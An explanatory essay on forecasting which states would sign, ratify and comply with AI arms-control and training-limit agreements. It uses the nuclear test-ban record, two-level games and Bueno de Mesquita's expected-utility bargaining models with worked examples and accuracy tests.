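# Predicting whether states will sign and keep agreements on AI

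## What a forecast of treaty behaviour has to predict

Diplomats, researchers and campaigners are now trying to extend arms control, in which governments agree to limit weapons, to artificial intelligence. Their proposals range from rules for particular weapons to a halt in building the most capable AI systems. For any of these proposals, the practical question is which states would join and which of those would keep the agreement. Political scientists have studied this question for treaties in general for decades. They have calculated the outcome of negotiations from the parties' aims and power, used game theory to analyse arms races, had people (and lately language models) play the role of leaders, and searched the record of past treaties for patterns.

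A forecast has to predict something more definite than whether a state will "join" or "keep" an agreement. A government can support talks, which commits it to little more than sending diplomats. It can vote for a resolution in the UN General Assembly. It can endorse a political declaration, a public statement of intent without legal force, like the one that governments issued at the Bletchley Park summit on AI in 2023. It can sign a treaty, which states an intention to join, and later ratify it, which makes the state legally bound. It can comply, which means doing what the agreement requires, whether or not the agreement is the reason. It can also withdraw. The record of nuclear arms control doesn't support treating these as steps in a fixed order, where a state that has reached a later step must have taken the earlier ones and will probably stay there.

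### The United States and the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would outlaw all nuclear explosions. The United States took part in the negotiations and co-sponsored the UN General Assembly resolution that adopted the text, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). President Bill Clinton signed the treaty that September. Ratification needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but in October 1999 only 48 senators voted for it and 51 voted against, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

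Yet the United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992. It has kept to the central rule of a treaty that it refused to ratify, and the treaty can't have started this restraint, which began four years earlier. American law no longer requires it either. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ban Congress passed in 1992 would lapse if a foreign state tested after September 1996, and several have. The restraint is now a policy that successive presidents have chosen to continue.

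That policy came into doubt in October 2025, when President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary denied that this meant explosions. In November the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution calling for the treaty to enter into force, while 168 states voted in favour and three abstained, the news agency IPS reported in *EEUU aislado en la ONU sobre el tratado contra las pruebas nucleares* (2025). It had abstained during Trump's first term and voted in favour in other years. By late September 2026 the United States had still not tested, according to the Council on Foreign Relations in *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The absence of a test is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because the United States aims only to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of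 a president's decision.

Someone who predicted in 1996 that the United States would sign the test ban treaty was right, but would have been wrong to infer from the signature that it would ratify. Someone who predicted in 1999 that it would soon test because it had rejected the treaty would also have been wrong. Other states have broken the sequence at different points. Pakistan voted for the 2025 resolution but has never signed the treaty. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the American position, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем*. Its deputy foreign minister has nonetheless said that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first, according to WTOP News's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

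### What the parties to an AI agreement would give up

AI agreements differ in what they cost the states that join, and the cost affects which of these events is worth forecasting.

Limits on military uses of AI reduce a government's options in war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses the term "military AI arms control" for diplomatic frameworks that limit military applications posing substantial risks to public safety, deterrence or the global balance of power. The term covers the long-running talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

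Limits on developing advanced systems affect civilian life much more, since the companies that train these systems also sell them to offices and hospitals. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic if anyone builds it soon. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting training runs that take more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The prohibition would restrict developers immediately, because they estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips, worth roughly half a million dollars in 2025,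 would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would cede its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry would lose money, and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

States give up far less when they exchange information or warnings. Diplomats call these exchanges confidence-building measures, and Fujimoto and Benz separate them from arms control proper because they reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, without agreed limits. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were establishing the channel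 so that either could promptly warn the other, as the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Parties to an AI incident channel give up some secrecy, and even that may be hard to get from them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. A useful forecast would therefore predict whether a government that learns of an embarrassing accident will use the channel, since a forecast that both will announce one is of little use. For limits on training, forecasts should address signing before compliance, because it is still very uncertain whether the United States and China would agree to such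 limits.

### Expected utility

Many of the models start from expected utility. To find the expected utility of an action, an analyst multiplies each possible outcome's value to the actor by that outcome's probability, then adds the results.

Suppose a government is considering a treaty with one rival that limits the training of large AI systems. If it joins and the rival complies, the result is worth 80 to it. If it joins and the rival cheats in secret, the result is worth 10. Staying out and carrying on with the race is worth 50. The government puts the chance that the rival complies at 60%. Then:

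Expected utility of joining = 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 10 = 52

That is more than 50, so the model predicts that the government joins. If its confidence in the rival falls to 50%, joining is worth only 45, and the model predicts that it stays out. The break-even point is the probability p at which 80p + 10(1 − p) = 50, which gives p = 4/7, or about 57%.

The numbers have no units. Doubling them all, or adding 100 to each, would leave the decision unchanged. The break-even probability depends only on where the middle value lies between the worst outcome and the best. Here it is four-sevenths, because 50 lies four-sevenths of the way from 10 to 80. The analyst therefore needs only relative values, but a small change in one of them can reverse the prediction. If the analyst had set the value of staying out at 55 instead of 50, the same government with the same 60% confidence would have refused to join.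 Nobody can measure what an AI lead is worth to a government that precisely.

### What an actor-based model assumes

An actor-based model derives a decision from the aims, beliefs and power of named actors. To build one, the analyst must say who the actors are. Each must have ordered preferences, meaning that it ranks the outcomes consistently. If it prefers a treaty to a race, and a race to surrendering its lead, it must also prefer the treaty to surrendering its lead. To calculate the 52 above, the analyst also needs to know how much an actor prefers one outcome to another. Each actor must also hold beliefs about what it can't observe, such as the 60% chance that the rival complies.

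The remaining assumption is that preferences are stable, meaning that what an actor wants stays fixed over the period of the forecast. Beliefs can still change. In the example, the government could learn that the rival was building a hidden data centre, lower its 60% to 30%, and stay out. A model can handle that because the government's preferences are the same as before. But suppose a new AI system turns out to be so useful in war that staying out of the treaty is now worth 55. If that happens after the analyst collects the numbers but before the government decides, the forecast fails, even though every number in it was correct when it was collected.

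The American votes on the test ban show how hard it is for outsiders to tell a change in preferences from a change in beliefs. The United States went from voting yes to abstaining in Trump's first term, and in 2025 it voted no. Its preferences may have changed, or it may have come to believe that Russia and China were testing in secret. It may also be a mistake to treat the United States as a single actor, and the votes may have changed because different people were in office. That can't be the whole explanation, since Trump was president for both the abstentions and the vote against.

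### State, leader or faction

The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) argued in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* that treating each state as one actor with one set of preferences, though the simplest choice, is often badly misleading. He wrote that a state's central decision-makers disagree about the national interest on nearly every important issue, and he proposed treating "the state" as a plural noun.

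Putnam's alternative is the two-level game, in which a leader negotiates at two tables at once. At the international table (Level I), the leader bargains with foreign counterparts. At the domestic table (Level II), the leader needs legislators, ministries, interest groups and advisers to accept the deal. Putnam calls this acceptance "ratification", which covers any domestic decision needed to endorse or carry out the deal, so a trade union that refuses to cooperate can block ratification just as a senate can. The leader's win-set is the set of all deals that would be accepted at home. Agreement is possible only where the parties' win-sets overlap.

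Suppose the strictness of an AI training limit is measured on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 100 (a complete halt). Domestic groups in one country would accept anything up to 60, and those in the other would accept nothing below 40, so any deal between 40 and 60 can pass. Now suppose the first country's constitution requires a two-thirds majority, and the extra legislators its leader needs will go no higher than 45. Only a deal between 40 and 45 can then pass, so the first country's negotiator gets nearly everything the country wanted. A small win-set is therefore a bargaining advantage, but if those legislators will go no higher than 35, no deal is possible.

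The two-level game also separates two ways of breaking a promise. Voluntary defection is cheating, where a government could keep its word but chooses not to. Involuntary defection happens when a leader makes a promise in good faith but can't get it through at home. Clinton's failure to get the test ban ratified looks like involuntary defection. The distinction matters for a forecast because inspectors may deter cheating, but they can't secure approval at home, which the test ban failed to win when 51 senators voted against it.

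Some evidence suggests that looking at politics inside the state improves prediction. Putnam cites a study of international crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who started by assuming that each state acts as a single unit but found that the top decision-makers were divided in half of their cases. They concluded that understanding the internal bargaining makes outcomes significantly easier to predict. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues used a database of 128 arms control agreements to look for what explains the gap between signing and ratifying. Neither the number of verification mechanisms (ways for parties to check on each other) nor the presence of dispute procedures had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. They think domestic politics explains the gap, which is plausible, but they draw this from earlier literature and individual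 cases, and their own data could not test it.

Adding factions makes forecasting harder, however, because the analyst has to estimate each one's preferences, beliefs and power. Public statements can mislead. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, posed as reluctant to stimulate his economy, and Putnam reports that only his closest advisers suspected he privately favoured it. Anyone who had coded Schmidt's position from his speeches would have put him on the wrong side. China is harder still, because outsiders see very little of its ratification process, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe as a matter of strategic calculation and bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. Domestic opposition isn't fixed either. *The ratification premium*, an article on hawkish and dovish presidents, stresses that even democratic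 leaders can get round constraints by cutting deals with other elites.

The choice of which actors to model probably depends on the event. For a UN vote or a hotline, the leader and a few officials may be enough. For US ratification, a model without the Senate is close to useless. For a limit on AI training, the domestic actors have to include the AI companies, because private firms rather than governments are leading the technology's development.

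### When a forecast counts as a success

A forecaster has to write down the inputs and commit to a prediction before the event, because afterwards it is too easy to find numbers that fit, as the step from 50 to 55 showed. An account of the Senate's 1999 vote written in hindsight may be a good explanation without being a prediction.

The outcome also has to be clear enough that people who disagree about everything else would agree on whether it happened. "The United States will ratify by the end of 2030" meets this test, but "the United States will support the treaty" is too vague. Compliance can be hard to determine, even for nuclear tests. The test ban forbids explosions of any yield, and the State Department has said since 2019 that Russia has carried out nuclear weapons experiments with a yield above zero. Russia denies testing. The two governments would therefore disagree about whether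 a forecast that "Russia will comply" had come true, but a forecast that the treaty's monitoring network will detect no Russian explosion could be settled. Scher and colleagues predict that a coalition led by the United States and China could probably attract nearly all other states. This may well be true, but they give no date, number of states or definition of joining, so nobody could show that it was wrong.

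Most forecasts of this kind are probabilities, which a single event can't refute. If an analyst gives ratification a 30% chance and it happens, the analyst may have been unlucky. A common remedy is to score many forecasts together by squaring the gap between each stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.09, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

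Finally, the model must beat a baseline forecast, a simple rule that anyone could apply without it. High accuracy often looks less impressive against such a baseline. In the November 2025 vote on the test ban, the rule "every state votes yes" was right for 168 of the 172 states that voted or abstained, or 98%. For ratification, the rule "nobody changes" would have been wrong only about Tonga. The Congressional Research Service counted 178 ratifications in December 2025, and Tonga's brought the total to 179 by September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). A model could match either rule's accuracy and still be of no use to a diplomat. To be useful, it has to identify the exceptions in advance, and the United States was one of the four in the 2025 vote.

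## How expected-utility bargaining models work

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, built the best-known actor-based model for forecasting negotiations. Experts score each party on a few scales, and the model predicts where the bargaining will end. *A decision making model* (Bueno de Mesquita, 1997) describes it as a tool that sacrifices some theoretical purity for practical use. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) presents a later, more elaborate version.

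Bueno de Mesquita has not published the code of his original model because his former firm owns it. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, three researchers at Australia's defence science organisation, therefore reconstructed the calculation from his papers. In *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, they largely reproduced the results of an example he published in 1994 but could not reproduce one from 1997. Some details of the original model thus come from their interpretation rather than his account.

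### Scoring the actors

The analyst starts with one question whose possible answers lie along a line. For autonomous weapons, 0 could stand for no new rules and 100 for a binding ban. *An introduction to the KAPSARC Toolkit for Behavioral Analysis (KTAB)* (Wise, Lester and Efird, 2015), a guide to open-source software for such models, advises keeping the question narrow enough that an expert can place every actor without saying "it depends". Equal distances on the line should also mean roughly equal changes in consequences, so that moving from 25 to 50 matters about as much as moving from 50 to 75.

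Possible treaties are hard to place on a single line because they vary in both breadth and legal force. One text might be broad and voluntary, another narrow and binding. Adding a second line creates a different problem, because the median voter theorem, which underlies the simplest forecast, holds in several dimensions only under very artificial assumptions.

Each actor then gets three scores. One is its position, which is the outcome it openly supports when the talks begin. The expert shouldn't guess where the actor will settle. The position need not be sincere, so Schmidt's public stance at the Bonn summit would count as his position.

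Influence is how far an actor could move others if it used all its means. The most influential actor usually gets 100, and the other scores have to make sense when added together to compare coalitions. In an example from Wise and colleagues, a leader has two subordinates, neither of whom can block the leader alone. If the two can easily do so together, each might get 70. If together they can only just block the leader, each gets 50. An expert who gives a state 60 because it is "fairly powerful" is therefore also making claims, perhaps without noticing, about the strength of every coalition it could join.

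Salience is how much the actor cares about this issue compared with its other concerns. On the scale that Wise and colleagues use, a score below 10 means the actor hardly cares, 40 to 60 means the issue is among its top three or four, and above 80 means it is the top priority.

The scores usually come from interviews with specialists. Wise and colleagues concede that what an actor really wants is probably unknowable, and that in a narrow sense the model only works out what an expert's own view of the situation implies. That can still be useful, since people are bad at tracing the consequences of a dozen judgements at once, but the model can't correct an expert's mistaken view of China.

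An actor need not be a state, but it has to act as a single unit. When an organisation is divided, the analyst should split it into separate actors. In forecasts about the Iraq war, Senturion, a related model that the US National Defense University tested, overestimated how willing European governments would be to support American operations. Abdollahian, Baranick and colleagues, who report this in *Senturion* (2006), think the reason was that they had entered France and Germany as single actors and left out the domestic politics that constrained each country's leaders. Analysts can also apply such models to politics inside one state. *Analyzing Coalitions in China's Policy Formulation* (2016), for example, used the KTAB software to study how coalitions form within the Chinese elite over state-owned energy companies.

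### The balance of influence

The five governments in the table below are invented. A is a military power that wants almost no rules on autonomous weapons, and E is a small state that campaigns for a ban. Salience runs from 0 to 1, and each government's weight is its influence multiplied by its salience.

| Actor | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 0.7 | 70 |
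| B | 20 | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |
| C | 50 | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| D | 90 | 40 | 0.8 | 32 |
| E | 100 | 20 | 0.9 | 18 |

Their weights add up to 214. The weighted mean multiplies each position by its weight, adds the results and divides by the total:

(10 × 70 + 20 × 54 + 50 × 40 + 90 × 32 + 100 × 18) / 214 = 8,460 / 214 ≈ 39.5

The weighted median is the position with at least half the weight at or below it and at least half at or above it. Half of 214 is 107. A has only 70, but A and B together have 124, so the weighted median is B's position, 20.

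The original model uses the median, based on a theorem that the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. Suppose the current proposal is 20 and someone proposes 50 instead. A and B prefer 20, and their combined weight of 124 beats the other three's 90. If someone proposes 10, everyone except A prefers 20, and their combined weight of 144 beats A's 70. No other proposal can defeat 20, so the bargaining stops there. The proof assumes that every actor prefers outcomes closer to its own position and puts its full weight behind the closer of two proposals, however small the difference.

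The second assumption suits a committee, where members can vote without giving anything up. It suits states less well, because they use up money and favours when they exert influence, and they will probably push harder when more is at stake. Wise and colleagues use a different theorem here, under which the winner is the position with the highest total weighted attractiveness. If attractiveness falls in a straight line with distance, the winner is again the weighted median. If it falls with the square of the distance, so that actors mind big concessions much more than small ones, the winner is the weighted mean. The difference between 20 and 39.5 therefore depends on how much more governments mind big concessions than small ones, which nobody has measured for autonomous weapons.

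Small errors in the scores can also shift the median abruptly. If the experts cut A's influence from 100 to 52, the weighted median stays at 20. If they cut it to 51, the median jumps to 50, while the mean moves only from 45.0 to 45.2.

### Whether to challenge a rival

The model then takes the actors in pairs. Each asks whether to challenge the other, which means demanding that the other adopt its position. In the formulas, A is any actor considering a challenge and B is its target, so they are not the A and B of the table:

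Value of challenging = S_B[P_A U_win + (1 − P_A)U_lose] + (1 − S_B)U_win

Value of not challenging = Q U_statusquo + (1 − Q)[T U_improves + (1 − T)U_worse]

The symbols mean the following:

- S_B is B's salience, which serves here as the probability that B resists.
- P_A is the probability, in A's judgement, that A wins if B resists, given the support that each side can expect from the others.
- U_win is the value to A of B adopting A's position, and U_lose is the value to A of having to adopt B's.
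- Q is the probability that B stays where it is if A leaves it alone, and U_statusquo is what that is worth to A.
- T is the probability that, if B does move, the move helps A. U_improves and U_worse are the values to A of a helpful and a harmful move.

If the first value is larger, A challenges. T depends on where the actors stand, because the model assumes that an actor under no pressure drifts towards the weighted median. If the median lies between A and B, any drift brings B closer to A, and T is 1. If B stands between A and the median, B drifts away from A, and T is 0.

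Suppose that D, at 90, is considering a challenge to C, at 50. C's salience is 0.5. Let D's chance of winning be 0.4, with U_win at 1, U_lose at 0, Q at 0.5 and U_statusquo at 0.5. The median is 20, so C would drift away from D. T is therefore 0, and U_worse is set at 0.25. Then:

Value of challenging = 0.5 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7

Value of not challenging = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (0 + 1 × 0.25) = 0.375

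D challenges C. The 0.4 chance of winning is an assumption, and probably too high. Scholz and colleagues calculate this chance from the weight behind each side, which gives about 0.23 here because only D and E, with 50 of the total weight of 214, are closer to D than to C. With 0.23, the challenge is still worth about 0.62. D would challenge even if it were certain to lose a contest, because there is a 50% chance that C doesn't resist and the formula has no term for losses from a failed challenge.

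This result depends heavily on treating salience as a probability. A salience of 0.5 means that autonomous weapons are among C's top three or four concerns. A government with other priorities plausibly gives way more often, but there is no particular reason it should give way exactly half the time.

C makes the same calculation about D. D's salience is 0.8, and C's chance of winning is 0.6 if D's is 0.4. If D drifted from 90 to the median at 20, it would be 30 points from C instead of 40. That is slightly better for C, so T is 1. With U_improves at 0.75, C gets 0.68 from challenging and 0.625 from leaving D alone, which narrowly favors a challenge, so C challenges too.

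Q matters more when C's two options are close in value. Suppose C's chance of winning were 0.5, so that its challenge was worth 0.6. With Q at 0.5, which Bueno de Mesquita uses when he has no independent measure of it, leaving D alone would be worth 0.625, so C would not challenge. With Q at 1, leaving D alone would be worth only 0.5, and C would challenge. Scholz and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real data. They needed Q at 1 to reproduce the 1994 example, and setting it to 0.5 completely changed the predicted relations of two countries with the Netherlands.

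The original model also adjusts for each actor's attitude to risk. It adds up how much the other actors would expect to gain by challenging a given actor. If the total is small, the model treats the actor as risk-averse, on the assumption that it has chosen a safe position. The model then converts the total into an exponent between 0.5 and 2 and uses it to recalculate how much the actor values each outcome. Scholz and colleagues say that one of the constants in this conversion seems arbitrary.

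### How positions shift

When both members of a pair expect to gain from a challenge, as C and D do, the model predicts a conflict with an uncertain outcome. When neither does, they leave each other alone. When only one expects to gain and the other expects to lose, the one that expects to lose concedes an amount that depends on the ratio of the two expectations. Suppose two actors stand 40 points apart, the stronger expects to gain 0.4 from a challenge, and the weaker expects to lose 0.1. The weaker moves a quarter of the distance (0.1/0.4), or 10 points, toward the stronger. If its expected loss is larger than its rival's expected gain, it gives in entirely.

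An actor may receive demands from several others in the same round. According to Scholz and colleagues, it accepts the most enforceable demand, and if several are equally enforceable, it accepts the one that requires the smallest move. Everyone's position then changes, the model calculates a new median, and another round begins.

The forecast therefore depends on when the rounds stop. The 1994 example concerned how many years ten European governments would delay emission standards for medium-sized cars. Scholz and colleagues found a median of 8.4 years after the first round and 9.9 after each of the next four. The median then fell to 7.4 and rose to 8.8 and 9.6 in the following two rounds. They saw no reason in the algorithm for it ever to settle. The governments agreed on 8.833 years, so an analyst could have come close or missed by more than a year, depending on the round chosen.

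A round also has no fixed length in calendar time. Bueno de Mesquita asks experts how much time is likely to pass between rounds, so a forecast that states will agree "by 2030" requires another judgement from them. Abdollahian and colleagues limit Senturion's forecasts to about two years, because outside shocks to the actors become very likely after that.

### What the 2011 model adds

In the newer model, each pair of actors plays a longer game. One actor makes a proposal, and the other can accept it or make a counter-proposal. Either can then offer a compromise or try to coerce the other, and the target of coercion can resist or back down. Five actors produce 20 games in every round, because each pair plays twice, with a different actor going first each time.

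Neither side knows what kind of opponent it faces. A hawk would rather pay the costs of coercion than compromise, while a dove would rather compromise. A retaliatory actor defends itself under coercion, while a pacific one yields to avoid further costs. Each actor starts by giving its rival a 50% chance of being a hawk and a 50% chance of being retaliatory. It then revises these beliefs by Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability. Suppose a retaliatory C would reject D's opening demand 80% of the time and a pacific C only 20% of the time. If C rejects it, the probability that C is retaliatory becomes:

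(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

These beliefs matter because coercion now has costs. Bueno de Mesquita distinguishes the cost of coercing (φ), the extra cost of meeting resistance (α), the cost of resisting a rival's coercion (τ) and the cost of yielding to it (γ). Let N be the average value of the two sides' terms, weighted by their chances of prevailing. Let V be the value of the rival accepting one's own terms and L the value of accepting the rival's. If ρ is the probability that the rival is retaliatory and δ the probability that it is a dove, then in slightly simplified notation:

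Value of coercing = ρ(N − α − φ) + (1 − ρ)(V − φ)

Value of offering a compromise = δN + (1 − δ) × the larger of (L − γ) and (N − τ)

In the second line, a dove accepts the compromise. A hawk responds with coercion, and the actor that made the offer then yields or resists, whichever is less bad for it.

In the earlier example of D and C, suppose that V is 1, L is 0, N is 0.4, α and τ are 0.2, and φ and γ are 0.1. At first, D thinks C is equally likely to be pacific or retaliatory. Coercion is then worth 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, and offering a compromise is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so D coerces. After C's rejection raises ρ to 0.8, coercion is worth only 0.26, and D offers a compromise instead, even though its preferences haven't changed. The original model has no equivalent of this change, because its actors don't learn about one another's type.

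Experts must also give each actor a fourth score, for resolve, from 0 if it refuses any compromise to 100 if it would accept any outcome for the sake of a deal. A higher score therefore means less resolve. Unless coercion has made an actor give in, a proposal affects it only if the required move, as a percentage of the range of positions, is smaller than its resolve score. If C's score is 30 and positions span the whole scale, C will consider moving from 50 to 70 but not to 90. An actor's new position is the weighted mean of the credible proposals it receives.

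Influence, salience and resolve can also change between rounds, but only in response to the bargaining. Someone has to alter the scores by hand to account for changes from outside the talks.

The game stops when the actors' combined payoffs, or their combined utility including what they gain or lose from games between others, would fall in the next round. This rule is convenient for the analyst, but real negotiators don't stop because their combined payoff is about to fall, and a government that is still gaining has good reason to continue.

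### Theory and rules of thumb

The equations can make the whole procedure look like a deduction from game theory, when only some of its steps are.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Actors choose the option with the higher expected utility | Rational-choice theory |
| The weighted median defeats every other position | A theorem, given one dimension and full use of weight |
| Actors revise beliefs by Bayes' rule and play equilibrium strategies within each pair (2011) | Game theory |
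| Q equals 0.5 | A default for want of a measurement |
| Risk exponents run from 0.5 to 2 (original) | A conversion with an apparently arbitrary constant |
| Actors bargain in pairs and look one round ahead (2011) | A concession, because the full game is too hard to solve |
| The sizes of the four costs and the changes in scores between rounds (2011) | Bueno de Mesquita's rules of thumb |
| The stopping rule (2011) | A rule of thumb that he calls arbitrary |

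Bueno de Mesquita writes that other people's rules are likely to be as sensible and reliable as his, and leaves it to future work to find out how much the choice matters. This is a large gap, because if two sensible stopping rules gave different forecasts for the same talks, a diplomat could not use game theory to decide which to believe. His one piece of evidence for his choices is that the forecasts became less accurate when he removed the actors' uncertainty about each other's costs. This suggests that including the uncertainty helps, but it is little evidence about the other rules.

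To account for errors in the experts' scores, he runs the model many times with slightly different inputs and reports a 95% confidence interval. This is better than reporting a single number, but the interval covers only what he varies. If he holds the model's rules fixed, it leaves out any error in them.

### From a position to a signature

Both models forecast a point on a scale, but a government deciding on a finished treaty can only sign or not sign. A forecast of 39.5 is not a 39.5% chance of a ban, and it doesn't show which of the five governments would join.

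To predict who will sign, the analyst has to compare the negotiated text with the alternative for each government. Suppose that the talks produce a text at 39.5 and that the alternative is no new rules, at 0. A government that prefers outcomes closer to its own position will want the text only if that position is above the halfway point, 19.75. C, D and E are well above it and sign. B also signs, but it is above the halfway point by only a quarter of a point, a margin far smaller than any expert can score. A refuses, so the treaty lacks the most influential of the five states. This comparison is still too simple, because a government may do best by staying out while its rivals accept limits.

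The underlying difficulty is that the models describe a group that can overrule its members. Wise and colleagues state that not all actors need to accept the outcome, since strong actors may overrule weak ones. The Encyclopedia of Public Choice likewise presents the median voter model as a way to discuss majority rule. A coalition of states, however powerful, cannot sign a treaty for another state the way a cabinet can bind a minister it has outvoted.

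A consensus rule makes the difference larger, because a single state can then block the text entirely. The main forum for talks on autonomous weapons, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), works by consensus. A's position, 10, is as far from 0 as from 20, so A will block anything above 20. If A's influence fell from 100 to 1, the weighted median would jump to 50, but A could still block anything above 20. Under majority voting with one vote per state, the median would be C's position, 50, regardless of how much influence each state has. An analyst therefore needs to know the decision rule to tell which of these numbers is the forecast.

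Influence still matters under consensus. The other governments can't outvote A, so they have to persuade or pressure it not to block a text, and the forecaster has to predict whether A will change its position.

The models are better suited to decisions within a single government, where a winning coalition can commit the rest. An analyst could use one to predict whether a country will sign a particular text, with its ministries, legislators and companies as the actors. But the decision rule still matters. If all 100 US senators vote on ratification, the outcome depends on the 67th most favourable, whose position may be far from the median.

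## How accurate bargaining forecasts have been

The arbitrary rules in these models would matter much less if the forecasts were usually right. Supporters of the original model claim that its forecasts are right about 90% of the time, a figure that comes mainly from the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Tests on European Union decisions and on the Paris climate agreement have been less favorable.

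### The CIA's figure of 90%

Stanley Feder, who spent 20 years as a political analyst and intelligence officer, evaluated the original model at the CIA. Bueno de Mesquita reports that in Feder's evaluations, the model was accurate about 90% of the time in more than 1,700 cases. A Hoover Institution article quotes Feder as saying that the agency made the forecasts before the events happened, so nobody could have adjusted the inputs to fit a known outcome.

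Bueno de Mesquita himself complains that most of the assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy. Feder did distinguish forecasts that were "on target", meaning that they pointed in the right direction, from those that hit the "bull's eye", meaning that they were exactly right. The 90% figure is for forecasts that were on target. The model hit the bull's eye about 60% of the time, and the experts who supplied its inputs did so about 30% of the time.

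The two standards can give very different results. Suppose a model forecasts an AI training limit at 30 on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 100 (a complete halt), and governments agree on 60. The forecast might count as on target because it correctly predicted some limit, but it would badly mislead a company deciding whether to build a data centre.

Kesten Green objected in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2002 that the analysts who supplied the inputs were also right about 90% of the time. If so, an agency could skip the model and ask the analysts. Bueno de Mesquita replies that Green ignored Feder's finding that the model did twice as well as the analysts on precision. Feder also reported that when the model and the experts disagreed, the model was right.

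These figures are consistent only if the model and the experts disagreed mostly about details. If the model had been right in many disagreements about direction, it would have scored higher than the experts on direction, but both scored about 90%. For treaty membership, this favours Green, because a state either signs or doesn't, so direction is nearly all that matters. Precision would help only when a state's decision depends on the exact terms, as with government B in the invented example, which signed by a margin of a quarter of a point.

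The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research found that political experts forecast poorly, doubted that the 90% hit rate meant much. He pointed out that someone who predicts no rain in Phoenix will also have an excellent hit rate, and that beating individual experts is easy because averaging forecasts routinely does it. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, answered with a sample of 18 questions on which the CIA had used his models, including who would replace Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. These questions were hard, so the comparison with Phoenix is unfair, but the list doesn't show how often a rule such as "nothing will change" would have been right.

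Outsiders can't easily check the record because the CIA still classifies the years in which it made these forecasts. Scholz and colleagues' reconstruction suggests that outsiders can roughly work out the method, but it isn't evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

Feder was also not a detached judge of the model. He told Science News, in *Mathematical Fortune-Telling*, that he had used it well over a thousand times since the early 1980s. His 90% figure also can't be compared with a general accuracy rate for American intelligence, because the agencies have never had a system for scoring their estimates, according to Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (2014).

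### Tests on European Union decisions

European Union (EU) decisions allow a better test because several teams have run different models on the same data. Such comparisons are exceptionally rare in political science, according to *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles*, a comment on one set of them. The main dataset, from *The European Union Decides* (2006) by Robert Thomson and colleagues, covers 162 issues. A forecast's error is its distance from the actual decision on a 100-point scale, so a forecast of 40 for a decision at 70 has an error of 30.

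Bueno de Mesquita ran his original and new models on these issues and on nine others for which experts had also scored each member's resolve. He compared their forecasts with the weighted average and the weighted median of the members' starting positions, which require no model of bargaining. The table gives mean errors. For the two models and the average, it uses the versions that treat all members as equally influential, which generally fitted the outcomes better than the versions that use a mathematical index of voting power.

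| Forecast | 9 issues with resolve scores | 37 issues with no fallback policy | All 162 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 8.9 | 16.9 | 22.8 |
| Original model | 21.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 |
| Weighted average | 11.8 | 19.4 | 22.5 |
| Weighted median | 29.4 | 19.8 | 28.2 |

The original model did badly on the 162 issues, with a mean error nearly eight points larger than that of the weighted average. It was even slightly less accurate than the weighted median of the starting positions, so its simulated challenges and concessions made the forecast worse. The new model did much better, but was only about as accurate as the weighted average. It gave exactly the same forecast as the weighted average on 63 issues.

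Christopher Achen, a political scientist on Thomson's project, had already found that the weighted average was at least as accurate as any of the more complex models the project tested. He argued that their added complexity doesn't improve accuracy enough to justify it. Bueno de Mesquita accepts the principle but points out that the average also depends on theory, which is the reason for weighting positions by influence and salience.

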